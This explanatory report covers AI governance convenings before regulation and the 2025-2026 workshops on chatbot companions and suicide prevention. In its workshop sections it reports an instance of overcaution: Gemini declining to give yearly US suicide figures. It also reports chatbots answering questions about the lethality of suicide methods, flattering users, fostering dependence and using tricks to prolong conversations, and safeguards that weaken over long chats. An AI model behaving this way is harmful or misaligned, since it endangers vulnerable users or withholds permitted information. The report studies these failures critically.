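# Industry-academic convenings and AI safety norms before regulation: how they work and what they produce

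## What an industry-academic convening is

An industry-academic convening is an invitation-only meeting, usually private, where companies, university researchers and other experts try to work out how to handle a shared problem. In artificial intelligence (AI), the problem typically involves a product whose behaviour no law yet covers, or covers only vaguely. Participants might discuss what a chatbot should do when a user mentions suicide, or what a company should test before it releases a powerful model. The convener, which may be a university, a foundation, a company or a nonprofit, calls the meeting, chooses the guests and usually writes up the result. Biologists held such a meeting in 1975, the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, and Stanford and the AI company Anthropic more recently held one on chatbot companions.

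Much of the practical writing on convenings comes from philanthropy. In *Gather*, a guidebook written with the Rockefeller Foundation, Flower and Muoio (2013) say that convenings typically involve 10 to 80 people and last from half a day to a week. They count a meeting as a convening only if the participants work together on one specific purpose for as long as it lasts, which excludes training sessions and regular staff meetings. Organisers may call the same kind of event a workshop, a symposium or a conference, so the name doesn't show whether it qualifies.

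The Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety is a good example. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports that Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought more than 45 people together in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. The paper's authors include staff of Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, and researchers from Princeton and Stanford.

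### How it differs from its neighbours

An academic conference is the easiest event to distinguish from a convening, because participants in a convening are expected to produce something together. At a conference, researchers present their work and leave with contacts and ideas for their own projects. Flower and Muoio consider that format a good fit when the aim is to help participants advance their own agendas.

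A convening brings together guests, some of whom may be critics of the companies, and the group normally breaks up when the meeting ends. A trade association, by contrast, has members and a standing organisation, and it speaks for an industry. The nearest thing to one among frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) is the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft formed in 2023, though its stated aim, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), is to advance safety research.

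Confusing a convening with a formal standards committee matters more, because governments give the committee's output special weight. The US Office of Management and Budget, in Circular A-119, *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, tells federal agencies to use such standards in preference to ones the government writes for itself, unless that would conflict with the law or prove impractical. To produce one, a body needs:

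- procedures open to any interested party;
- a balance of interests, with no single interest dominating;
- due process, meaning public procedures, notice of meetings and time to review drafts;
- a way to appeal;
- consensus, which means general agreement and not necessarily unanimity.

A convening that works from a guest list fails the first requirement, and it need not offer anyone an appeal. The contrast is less sharp for the balance requirement. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, note that balance has no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply it in ways that sometimes differ dramatically. A carefully composed workshop could well be better balanced than some standards committees, but it has no procedure that outsiders could use to require balance.

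Governments invite the participants to a government summit. The UK's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was the first international summit on AI safety. Private convenings are sometimes held around the same time as these events. The Columbia organisers met on the eve of a gathering of government AI safety institutes, and they intended their research agenda to inform France's AI Action Summit of February 2025.

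Finally, a self-regulatory body is a standing organisation that an industry runs or funds, which sets rules for its members and may enforce them. The closest equivalents in AI are industry consortia. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) treats the consortia of aviation and nuclear power as key to those industries' safety gains and draws lessons from them for AI. A convening can recommend founding a self-regulatory body, but it isn't a standing organisation itself, so it can't inspect companies afterwards.

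### The sequence, from trigger to law

Convenings that aim to change how companies behave go through roughly the same steps, or would if they all got far enough.

1. A trigger starts things off: a death, a lawsuit, a new capability, a bill in a legislature. An event goes in, and a question that several parties want answered comes out. Flower and Muoio advise against convening while an issue is still ill-defined; they would map the field first.
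2. A convener takes the question and turns it into a purpose, a budget and a date. The Rockefeller Foundation's *The Convening Playbook* (2026) asks for a purpose sharp enough to name the stakeholders and the outcome. One of its models is a meeting on AI safety at which leaders in law, journalism and medicine would write standards for their own fields.
3. Invitations turn the purpose into a list of people. The Rockefeller Foundation advises drawing it up at least four months ahead, with a reserve for each type of participant, and mixing people who have the authority to act with people who will do the work.
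4. Rules of confidentiality take in the guests' reasons for keeping quiet (employers, rivals, the press) and give out some freedom to talk. A common choice is the Chatham House Rule, from the London policy institute of that name. As Chatham House words it, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, where the speaker works or who else was present.
5. Discussion takes in what the guests know, often along with a background paper, and gives out points of agreement and disagreement. For the Columbia Convening, twelve people spent six weeks on a 40-page backgrounder.
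6. A written text takes the notes of the discussion and gives outsiders something to read: a report, a research agenda, a set of guidelines. Somebody must decide what stays in, and some conveners set an approval threshold, the share of participants who must support a passage before it survives.
7. Adoption carries the text into a company. What comes out is a public acceptance, or a change to a product or policy.
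8. Compliance takes the adopted text and gives out evidence that the company's conduct matches it. Adoption doesn't guarantee this. Jonas Schuett, whose work *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reviews, argues that pausing development costs AI companies so much that they have strong incentives to comply with their own safety commitments only superficially.
9. Sometimes a law follows. Legislators or regulators take in the text, the practice that grew from it or the failure of that practice, and give out a rule with penalties.

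A convening can stop at any of these. The Columbia Convening produced a research agenda, a map of technical safety tools and a map of content filters. François and colleagues say the work informed parts of the French summit, so it had some influence, but a company can't really comply with a research agenda or violate one. The order doesn't always hold, either. In the European Union, the AI Act came first, and the code of practice detailing its duties for general-purpose models followed, with heavy participation from industry.

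### Norm, guideline, commitment, law

One hypothetical question is whether a chatbot must give the number of a crisis line to a user who tells it she wants to die.

At first there is only a norm, a shared expectation about how companies should act. People at most chatbot companies think a decent product shows the number, though perhaps nobody has written this down. A company that leaves the number out risks little more than embarrassment.

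Then a convening publishes a voluntary guideline recommending that chatbots show a local crisis line in the first reply after any mention of suicide. Now that the expectation is written down, people can argue about it, such as whether a question about a novel counts as a mention, and test products against it. But no company has agreed to follow it yet, including those whose staff took part.

Next, five companies sign a statement that their chatbots will do this by 1 June. This is a signed commitment, with names and a date, so a journalist can check the five products on 2 June. A sixth company that didn't sign has no obligation. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes industry self-regulation in general as a floor that binds only the signatories. Even they are bound only weakly, since a signatory can usually withdraw with no penalty beyond damage to its reputation.

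Finally, a legislature passes a statute. Every company that offers a chatbot in the territory, including the sixth, must now show the number and can't avoid the requirement by changing its policy page. A regulator or a court can punish a company that doesn't comply.

The guideline and the commitment are both soft law, which Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* defines as a programme that "creates substantial expectations that are not directly enforceable by the government". The statute is hard law, and the unwritten norm is too informal to be either.

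Soft law is broader than industry rule-making. Gutierrez and Marchant identified 634 AI soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 or later. The public sector created 36%. Alliances of government, companies and nonprofits created another 21%, and alliances of companies and nonprofits without government, probably the nearest category to a convening, created 12%. Only about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The count stops three years before ChatGPT, so we can learn little from it about the chatbot products that companies and universities now meet to discuss. But weak enforcement is a general problem, because a programme the state can't back with penalties works only if the people who are supposed to follow it have some other reason to.

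Real arrangements often mix the types. The EU's code of practice on labelling AI-generated content is voluntary, but the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act still apply to companies that don't join. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) quotes the European Commission on this point. In the invented case, the equivalent would be a statute that requires companies to protect suicidal users and a guideline that describes one way to do it.

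### Why the period before regulation matters

When a product is new, the people who make it know the most about it. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that only the creators of frontier models were testing them, and that even they did not fully understand the technology. Government institutes have since begun testing models themselves, but outsiders still know far less than companies do about consumer products. A chatbot company can see how often users bring up suicide and what its chatbot replies. Legislators and psychiatrists who study suicide mostly can't. A convening that brings the company and the psychiatrists together is one way to find an answer that neither has alone.

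The other common argument is speed. Technology changes faster than legislatures can, which lawyers call the pacing problem. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant expected at best sporadic and piecemeal AI regulation for some years, with soft law filling most of the gap. Anyone can write or revise soft law, and it can apply across borders. He acknowledges its flaws in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, where he adapts Churchill's line about democracy to suggest that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for all the others. How long the gap lasts depends on the product and the place, and several US states have already begun to close it for companion chatbots.

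Practices that companies adopt before regulation can outlast that period, because later rules often refer to existing practice. *AI Companion Tech Governance* (2026), a slide deck from the law firm DLA Piper, groups Washington, Oregon and Idaho as states with newer chatbot laws, whose added requirements include basing protocols on "clinical best practices and expertise". A legislature that uses this wording leaves others to supply the practices, and a guideline from a workshop of clinicians and chatbot companies is an obvious source.

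The EU has gone further down this road. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers of the most advanced models to meet the "state of the art" in, among other things, model evaluation and risk modelling. The phrase lets the requirement move with the field without a formal revision. But as The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, neither the AI Act nor the code settles what qualifies or who has to be involved in deciding. The memo argues that acceptance by the providers should not be enough, and that the wider community of experts should validate a method before the EU's AI Office recognises it. (An early version went before a workshop of experts in October 2025, so a convening has already had a hand in the question.)

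In the United States, Circular A-119 similarly allows an agency that finds no suitable consensus standard to use a suitable standard from another source, which could in principle include a guideline from a closed meeting. The guideline would have to be fairly technical, since the circular's definition of a standard excludes institutional codes of ethics.

Some people see this later influence on regulation as a reason to start early. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued for "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain capability. He thinks voluntary adoption could serve as a prototype for regulation. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier models by December 2025, so regulators have some examples to copy or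 reject.

The same facts also suggest a risk of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. If companies hold the information, they choose how much of it to share. If early practice becomes the reference for later rules, whoever sets that practice has in effect drafted part of the law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues against the voluntary commitments that frontier developers made at the White House in July 2023 and later at the Seoul AI summit. The companies designed the commitments, defined the risks and selected the evaluation criteria. They report on themselves without outside verification and can revise the terms on their own.

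Including academics and clinicians partly answers this charge, because they can object to a convenient definition of risk before it is written down. But they can't inspect a company's work afterwards unless the text gives them some right to, and their independence depends on who chose them and who paid. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) faces the same problem in its plan for licensed private regulators, since some of the necessary expertise would probably come from people in the industry who may have a financial stake in it. The possible remedies it lists are divestment, a ban on recent industry employees as board members, and a cap on the share of staff with an industry background. A convener could apply versions of all three when choosing participants, but is not required to.

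Waiting for a statute wouldn't keep companies out of rule-making either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that industry participation significantly shaped the EU's general-purpose AI code, even though the code was written under a binding law. Companies are therefore likely to influence the rules whichever route a government takes. In a closed meeting, their involvement is easier to secure than a record that shows outsiders what they asked for and what they got.

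## The 2025 and 2026 workshops on chatbot companions and suicide prevention

In November 2025, Stanford University and Anthropic held an eight-hour, closed-door workshop on chatbot companions, which are chatbots that people treat as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies build products for this purpose, and many people use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT the same way. Anthropic, Apple, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft took part, along with academics and other experts. Most public information about the workshop comes from a WIRED report and is largely limited to what participants chose to share.

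Two companion specialists also attended: Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, and the maker of Candy.ai, a companion service for adults. Replika, one of the older companion apps, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, did not attend. Both had a stake in any guidelines for companions, and they would have less reason to follow guidelines they hadn't helped to shape.

Anthropic classified 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, on Claude.ai as affective, which roughly means that people brought personal or emotional concerns. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. If the company's own figures are right, it could accept strict limits on companion products with little effect on its business, while the same limits would affect Character.AI's main business. That might make Anthropic a fairer convener, or it might just make the company less concerned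 about rules for other companies' products.

### Agreement on teenagers, disagreement on adults

The participants broadly agreed that teenagers need protection. They also supported intervening when harmful patterns appear in a conversation, and better ways to check a user's age. Age checks matter for both of the other measures, because a company can't treat teenagers differently unless it knows which users are teenagers.

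Participants disagreed about how much freedom to give adults. Few people would object if a company's chatbot refused romantic roleplay when the user is a child. But the same roleplay is legal for adults, and refusing it replaces their judgement with the company's. Adults can also become dependent on a chatbot, though, and a company that earns money from long conversations has a reason not to look for the signs. Pooling expertise can't fully settle this disagreement, because people could agree on every fact about dependence and still give different weight to an adult's choice.

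Stanford promised to publish a white paper with guidelines in early 2026, but does not appear to have done so as of early October 2026. Companies therefore have no guidelines from the meeting to adopt, and outsiders cannot use them to test products. Participants may have used ideas from the meeting in their own work, but nobody who wasn't there could trace a product change back to it.

This workshop is easy to confuse with another Stanford event held the same month. *Spotlight on Responsible AI for Youth Mental Health and Wellbeing* (2025), from the Stanford Center for Youth Mental Health and Wellbeing, describes a one-day working session in early November on how to use generative AI to support young people's mental health without harming it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Character.AI, Google, TikTok and the California state assembly sent representatives. The session was much more open than the companion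 workshop. Young people sat on a panel, a high school student helped present the day, and youth leaders recorded interviews with experts for their website and Instagram. The organisers also promised a "vision document" for research, policy and industry, and planned to consult experts who had missed the event.

### Suicide prevention at OpenAI's offices

Partnership on AI focused its workshop more narrowly on what a chatbot should do when a user is suicidal or self-harming. The organisation is a nonprofit founded in 2016, with 145 partner organisations from industry, academia, civil society and the media. It says it is neither a trade group nor an advocacy organisation.

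Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, explain that they spent the months before the workshop consulting staff of AI companies, clinicians, evaluators, policy specialists and people who had been suicidal or had self-harmed. These conversations shaped the agenda and a background paper for participants, which the two later published with light edits. Two days before the workshop, Leibowicz and Saltz (2026) also made their case publicly in *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health*, pointing out that a chatbot may be some people's main or only source of support.

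On 5 and 6 March 2026, more than 50 people met at OpenAI's offices in New York. The companies Saltz and Leibowicz thank by name are OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Other named participants include the American Psychological Association, Mental Health America, Crisis Text Line, Common Sense Media and a digital psychiatry group at a Harvard teaching hospital. Google isn't on the list, although the background paper discusses its chatbot, Gemini. The list is incomplete, so Google may have attended. Under a modified Chatham House Rule, participants could attribute remarks to a person or organisation only with consent.

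The workshop had three goals:

- to form a group from different sectors that could go on working together;
- to compare current practice in product design, model training, content policy, evaluation and research, and find where people agreed and disagreed;
- to pick out the most important best practices on which consensus already existed, such as giving users details of crisis services, and develop detailed guidance for them.

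The organisers did not initially focus on enforcement or liability, though they hoped to prepare the ground for formal standards and to complement new laws such as California's on companion chatbots. They also excluded external oversight and products that other companies build on the big developers' models. Saltz and Leibowicz defend the focus on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by arguing that these have the most users, so changing them does the most good soonest. The discussion mainly covered English-language use and skewed towards the United States, although 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries.

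Leaving out oversight probably made it easier for the companies to speak. It also let the group agree on how a chatbot should behave without deciding who would check. Participants still partly returned to the question of oversight. They broadly agreed that it is not enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics, and made shared benchmarks a near-term priority. They also wanted a trusted third party to hold sensitive conversation data and make it available to researchers, so that no single company would control it.

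### What clinicians do and what chatbots do

Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist*, posted the week after the workshop, lists some of the questions under discussion: whether a chatbot should keep talking to a user in crisis, whether it should do more than link to a crisis line, and how companies can share their findings without exposing users. The background paper shows why clinical practice doesn't provide ready answers.

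Clinicians judge suicide risk by considering what a person says, recent events in their life, their access to lethal means and, above all, any history of self-harm or suicide attempts. Most chatbots don't have access to that history. Risk may also rise and fall within one conversation, so a system can't rely on detecting it once. Human experts predict suicide poorly too. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide in the next couple of years. A chatbot that treated every worrying message as an emergency would therefore be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

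The right response is just as hard to specify. A crisis number offers less than a safety plan, which a clinician and patient write together to cover warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and how to put lethal means out of reach. Clinicians also prefer a "warm handoff" to a referral alone, meaning that one provider personally connects the patient with the next. Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear the police or involuntary hospitalisation, so showing them a number and ending the conversation may amount to abandonment. One of the people consulted suggested thinking of a chatbot as a "gatekeeper". In one suicide-prevention method, gatekeepers are trained members of the public who ask direct questions, persuade the person to seek help and refer them to it.

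Saltz and Leibowicz also compared the companies' published policies as of February 2026. Most companies provided crisis resources, so this was already a norm in practice, but they differed in what else they did. Google's policy was to redirect a user at high risk to crisis information without continuing the conversation. OpenAI combined referrals with empathy and "grounding" exercises, which direct attention to the immediate surroundings. Anthropic ran a classifier that triggered a crisis banner. Meta gave developers using its Llama models a safety filter but let them decide whether to switch it on. They found no stated policy on the subject from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. As far as they knew, no company connected a suicidal user directly to a human helper or reported self-harm cases to the police.

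Independent tests suggest that these policies worked unevenly. In one that Saltz and Leibowicz describe, Santos and colleagues (2025) tested six chatbots for five behaviours that four licensed mental health professionals had defined as desirable: acknowledging the risk, showing concern, encouraging the user to seek help, naming a specific resource and inviting the user to keep talking. Many replies included some of these behaviours, but few models consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues (2025) found that an open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as the user showed more signs of risk, the opposite of good clinical practice.

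McBain and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation RAND, compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on questions that clinicians had sorted by risk. The three were largely consistent on the lowest- and highest-risk questions but inconsistent on those in between. Gemini declined even to give the number of suicides in the United States per year, while ChatGPT and Claude sometimes answered questions about how lethal particular methods are. The companies have since replaced all of these models, and Saltz and Leibowicz warn that companies may fix a fault before the paper about it comes out. A more persistent problem is that safeguards weaken over long conversations, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged. Tests that grade one reply to a single alarming message cannot detect this weakening.

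### What Partnership on AI promised and what it has published

In its post after the workshop, Partnership on AI committed to a standing advisory group on AI and mental health, a map of current practice, and three to five high-priority best practices with detailed guidance on implementing and evaluating them. It also said it did not want to produce research that goes unused.

Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* came out first. It draws on what company representatives said at the workshop and on the organisation's own analysis, and sorts the companies' responses into six types of intervention. It also covers problems the companies share. Some users don't want to be handed off because they prefer talking to the AI. Laws in different places may contradict each other or require measures that no evidence supports. Clinicians developed their guidance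 for conversations between humans, and nobody knows how well it applies to conversations with AI.

Saltz and Leibowicz revised their background paper after the workshop, and it still describes the advisory group as something Partnership on AI "is pursuing" and the best practices as forthcoming. Partnership on AI's *Topic* page for mental health dates the map to 11 June 2026, and in August the page listed nothing else. The listing is weak evidence by itself, because it also omits the background paper. Together, though, these signs suggest that five months after the workshop Partnership on AI had delivered one of its three outputs, plus a background paper that it hadn't listed among them.

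The workshop set no deadlines, so it isn't late, but the map was the easiest of the three to produce. A company can let a convener describe what its chatbot does without conceding that it should do anything else. A list of best practices would imply that some participants' current products fall short, perhaps while families are suing over a death. Producing such a list is a much better test of the workshop, and it isn't yet clear whether it can.

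### The iRAISE Lab on teenagers and human-like AI

The iRAISE Lab did produce a list of things chatbots should not do. This two-day, in-person workshop brought together company staff, child-safety groups and academic researchers to discuss AI that talks to teenagers as though it were a person. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) explains in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* that her organisation, everyone.AI, first asked product teams which decisions troubled them. The teams wanted to know how human a chatbot's persona should be, how often it should remind users that it isn't a person, whether to limit the length of conversations and how to handle suicidal thoughts. everyone.AI then consulted experts in child development, mental health and children's rights, and drafted a classification of human-like behaviours for the workshop to try out.

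In one exercise, small groups wrote two replies to the same message from a teenager whose best friend gets jealous when she talks to others. Both replies sensibly advised her to talk to her friend when calm, explain how she feels, and set a boundary if the jealousy continues. The cooler version added only that she could turn to a trusted adult if she felt stuck. In the warmer version, the chatbot claimed to have been through the same thing at her age, said "I'm here with you", and asked her to report back so that they could plan her next message together. Participants consistently rated the warmer version as riskier. A filter that looks for harmful content would pass both, since they differ in the relationship the chatbot offers.

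By the end, participants agreed on seven limits for users under 18. AI systems should not:

- take on sexual or romantic roles;
- encourage over-reliance or exclusivity, as in "only I understand you";
- leave any doubt that they aren't human;
- agree with everything by default;
- drop their caution when they know little about the user's situation;
- handle self-harm and similar disclosures weakly, without a clear route to human support;
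- use tricks that discourage the user from leaving.

Participants did not settle how warm a chatbot should be, since empathy may help a teenager seek help or may deepen her dependence. They also disagreed about whether the limits should cover only products for teenagers or every general-purpose chatbot a teenager might use in private. Limits on teen products alone would miss most of the use, while limits on all chatbots would give adults a product designed for 13-year-olds unless companies could tell users apart, which again raises the question of age checks.

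The agreement on teenagers is more credible because it matches what participants said at the Stanford and Anthropic workshop, but it is harder to reconcile with the suicide-prevention work. The iRAISE participants wanted "structured deflection" when a teenager discloses self-harm, so that she doesn't come to rely more on the AI. Saltz and Leibowicz worry about chatbots that deflect too soon, and the clinicians in the Santos study counted an invitation to keep talking as good practice. A designer could do both, for instance by having the chatbot stay in the conversation until the teenager has reached a person. Neither text specifies how long that should be or what the chatbot should do if she refuses, which a product team would need to know.

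Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges the exercise's limits. The guardrails reflect expert judgement and are not proof of any long-term effects on teenagers. Participants wrote the sample replies while playing the part of the AI, so the warmer ones may not match what real products produce. Young people contributed to the process but did not yet have a structural role in its methods and decisions. She calls the results a prototype and leaves the full rating method to a separate publication.

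### Two Stanford workshops, on measuring harm and on governing it

Any of these limits would be hard to enforce without a way to tell whether a chatbot is hurting people. The Stanford Center for Digital Health and the university's Tech Impact Policy Center put that problem to a workshop of researchers, industry representatives, policymakers and public health experts. According to the Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety*, they asked how to define and categorise chatbot harms, how to measure them in real use, and how measurement could better support efforts to reduce them.

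Their main recommendations were clearer categories of harm, more standardised measurement, and closer coordination between industry, academia and regulators. Participants also wanted to separate a harmful outcome from the mechanism that causes it and from the person's wider circumstances. Suppose a lonely student stops seeing his friends after months of talking to a chatbot. The withdrawal is the outcome, the chatbot's constant flattery might be a mechanism, and his earlier loneliness is part of the context. A company would need to measure both the flattery and the withdrawal to tell whether one contributes to the other. The conveners published a report of the workshop, but it isn't clear that this is the white paper promised after the November meeting, since it covers chatbot harms in general and they don't mention Anthropic as a partner.

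In June 2026 another part of the university, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), held a policy workshop on AI in mental health. Researchers, clinicians, policymakers, ethicists, AI developers and patient advocates spoke under the Chatham House Rule, after a public symposium the same day. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026) summarises three problems the group identified for further research.

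One problem is that the label "mental health AI" covers general chatbots, companions, wellness apps, purpose-built therapy models and software that writes up a therapist's notes, and legislators often fail to distinguish between them. A ban on AI in professional psychotherapy, for example, doesn't stop people from asking ChatGPT for therapy, and may lead more of them to do so. Another problem is evaluation. Companies hold most of the real conversations, and no meaningful arrangement exists for sharing them with independent researchers or regulators, so many reasonable safety rules are hard to justify or enforce. For example, sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could be especially bad for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who seek constant reassurance, but nobody outside the companies can say how often these users encounter it or how it affects them.

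States have introduced more than 140 bills on AI and mental health, and the group saw broad agreement on four measures that legislators could pass quickly: transparency requirements, crisis response, data protection, and parental controls for minors. A business model that depends on keeping users engaged is harder to address. The summary, written by four people at Stanford, finds little reason to expect the industry to regulate itself better than social media companies did, unless something rewards it for behaving responsibly. That is a blunt conclusion from a meeting that included AI developers, though the meeting's rules prevent us from knowing how many of them shared it. The summary also concedes that people with severe mental illness, young people, and people in the welfare and criminal justice systems have too little say in the debate.

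### The Coalition for Health AI guide

The closest thing to the detailed guidance that Partnership on AI promised came from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology developers, researchers and patient advocates that writes guidance on AI in health care. In July 2026, CHAI announced a best practice guide for wellness apps that use generative AI and a framework of methods and metrics for testing them, which it put on the code-sharing site GitHub for others to adapt and extend (CHAI, 2026).

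A work group wrote both over several months. Its members shared many of the concerns raised at the workshops: where wellness support turns into clinical care, how to make a chatbot engaging without encouraging dependence, and how to respond consistently to a crisis. They recommend that developers define a product's limits by how people use it, not how it is marketed. They also recommend matching safeguards to the level of risk, involving behavioural health experts throughout development, and not relying on a single performance score. They found that unhealthy attachment and some signs of crisis often emerge only over many chats, so testers need to follow users over time. Saltz and Leibowicz had reached much the same view about long conversations, as had the Stanford HAI group, which makes it one of the better-supported technical conclusions from these meetings.

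CHAI lists 16 members of the work group, from universities, health systems, patient organisations and companies such as Spring Health and Slingshot AI, which makes a therapy chatbot. None works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, the companies behind the most widely used chatbots. The guide argues that people will use any chatbot in ways its maker didn't intend, so much of the advice should apply to ChatGPT as well. Several of those companies attended Partnership on AI's workshop, but Partnership on AI hasn't yet produced the guidance. The work group also had months rather than two days, and it was writing for an industry with fewer users and probably less legal exposure, so it's hard to say which difference mattered most.

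### The workshops compared

| Workshop | Convener | Host | Participants | Confidentiality | Promised output | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companions, November 2025 | Stanford and Anthropic | Stanford | Six large technology companies, Character.AI, the maker of Candy.ai, academics and other experts | Closed doors | White paper with guidelines, early 2026 | None apparent by October 2026 |
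| Youth mental health, November 2025 | Stanford Center for Youth Mental Health and Wellbeing | Stanford | Five technology companies, researchers, clinicians, policymakers, young people | No rule stated; organisers named the companies | Vision document | Summary of the event |
| iRAISE Lab | everyone.AI | Not stated | Company staff, child-safety groups, academics | Not stated | Full framework for rating chatbot behaviour | Synthesis by Neugnot-Cerioli, with seven limits for under-18s |
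| Suicide prevention, March 2026 | Partnership on AI | OpenAI, New York | Over 50 people, from AI companies, mental health organisations and research, and people with lived experience | Modified Chatham House Rule | Advisory group, map of current practice, three to five best practices | Map of current practice; background paper by Saltz and Leibowicz |
| Chatbot harms | Stanford Center for Digital Health and Tech Impact Policy Center | Not stated | Researchers, industry, policymakers, public health experts | Not stated | Not stated | Report with recommendations |
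| Governing mental health AI, June 2026 | Stanford HAI | Stanford HAI | Researchers, clinicians, policymakers, AI developers, patient advocates | Chatham House Rule | Not stated | Summary of three policy challenges |
| Wellness apps, first half of 2026 (a work group) | CHAI | None; work over several months | 16 named members, none from the largest AI developers | Not stated; members named | Not stated | Best practice guide and testing framework |

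## Why rival companies and universities take part

A company that sends people to a workshop on chatbot safety gives up some of their time and risks telling its rivals something useful. The workshop may also produce a guideline that makes the company's product costlier or less popular. Economists who study why companies accept such drawbacks have mostly looked at pollution, and their usual explanation is that companies expect a law if they do nothing.

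### The threat of regulation

The standard model comes from Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) and their working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997). A regulator asks a company to cut its emissions voluntarily. If they can't agree, a law may follow. An agreement can be cheaper for both because the company has more freedom in how it makes the cuts and the regulator has less to administer. Segerson and Miceli find that, for a single company, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. The company will generally agree to larger cuts when a law is more likely.

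The simplest version needs three quantities. Let L be what the law would cost the company, p the chance of that law if there is no agreement, and V the cost of following the voluntary guideline. A company that refuses the guideline pays L with probability p and otherwise pays nothing, so its expected cost is p times L. A company that accepts pays V and, in this version, never faces the law. If it cares only about money, it accepts when

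V ≤ p × L

Suppose a law on companion chatbots would cost a company 100, and the company thinks the chance of it passing is 0.4. The company will accept a guideline that costs up to 40. If the chance falls to 0.1, it will accept only up to 10, even though the product and its risk to users have not changed.

This matters for a convener whose text takes months to write. A draft might contain three measures, which are showing a crisis line (cost 3), testing the chatbot over long conversations (7) and limiting how long teenagers can chat (25). The company accepts all three, at a total cost of 35, while p is 0.4. If legislators then lose interest after an election and p drops to 0.1, the company will still pay for the crisis line and the tests, which together cost exactly 10, but it will want the limit on teenagers' chats removed. The most expensive measure is cut first, and it could well be the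 one that would have protected users most.

A company can also change its mind after signing. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Wildeford says companies often make bold ethical commitments under public scrutiny and quietly drop them when conditions change. He gives the example of Google, which promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. This pattern fits the model, although the pressure in 2018 came from Google's employees, not a legislature.

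### Evidence from pollution

Some real agreements resemble the model. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, mention that the threat of a carbon tax prompted voluntary agreements in the German energy sector, and that Norwegian companies made theirs under the threat of a packaging tax.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, trace the threat of regulation to citizens who want a law and must inform themselves, organise and lobby to get it. Companies move first and can do just enough voluntarily that a campaign no longer seems worth the effort. They do this when organising is moderately difficult. If it is very hard, companies don't need to act, and if it is very easy, keeping citizens out of politics costs too much, so companies may do nothing and face the law.

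Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested part of this on 17 toxic chemicals that no American regulation covered at the time. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, according to the 1998 working version of their paper. States with more conservation-group members per head had lower releases, even after a statistical correction for the possibility that pollution makes people join such groups. But membership is only a stand-in for the threat of regulation. In 1987 the federal government also began requiring companies to disclose their releases, so embarrassment may explain some of the fall.

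People in other industries have said openly that they want to avoid government regulation. Maxwell and colleagues quote a technical director at the American home appliance manufacturers' association, who thought "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". For the AI workshops, this motive is mostly an inference from timing and incentives, though the number of state bills on AI and mental health makes it plausible.

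### What the simple model leaves out

The condition assumes that a guideline removes the threat of a law entirely, which no workshop can guarantee. If the guideline only lowers the chance of a law from 0.4 to 0.3, the company's expected saving is 0.1 × 100, or 10, so it should pay at most 10 for the guideline. This assumes that money spent on the guideline wouldn't also make the law cheaper to obey.

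Some evidence suggests that voluntary action lowers demand for laws. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. If the same holds for AI, companies at a workshop have a selfish reason to want their rivals there too. Replika and xAI did not attend the Stanford and Anthropic workshop, which would make any resulting guideline less useful to those who did.

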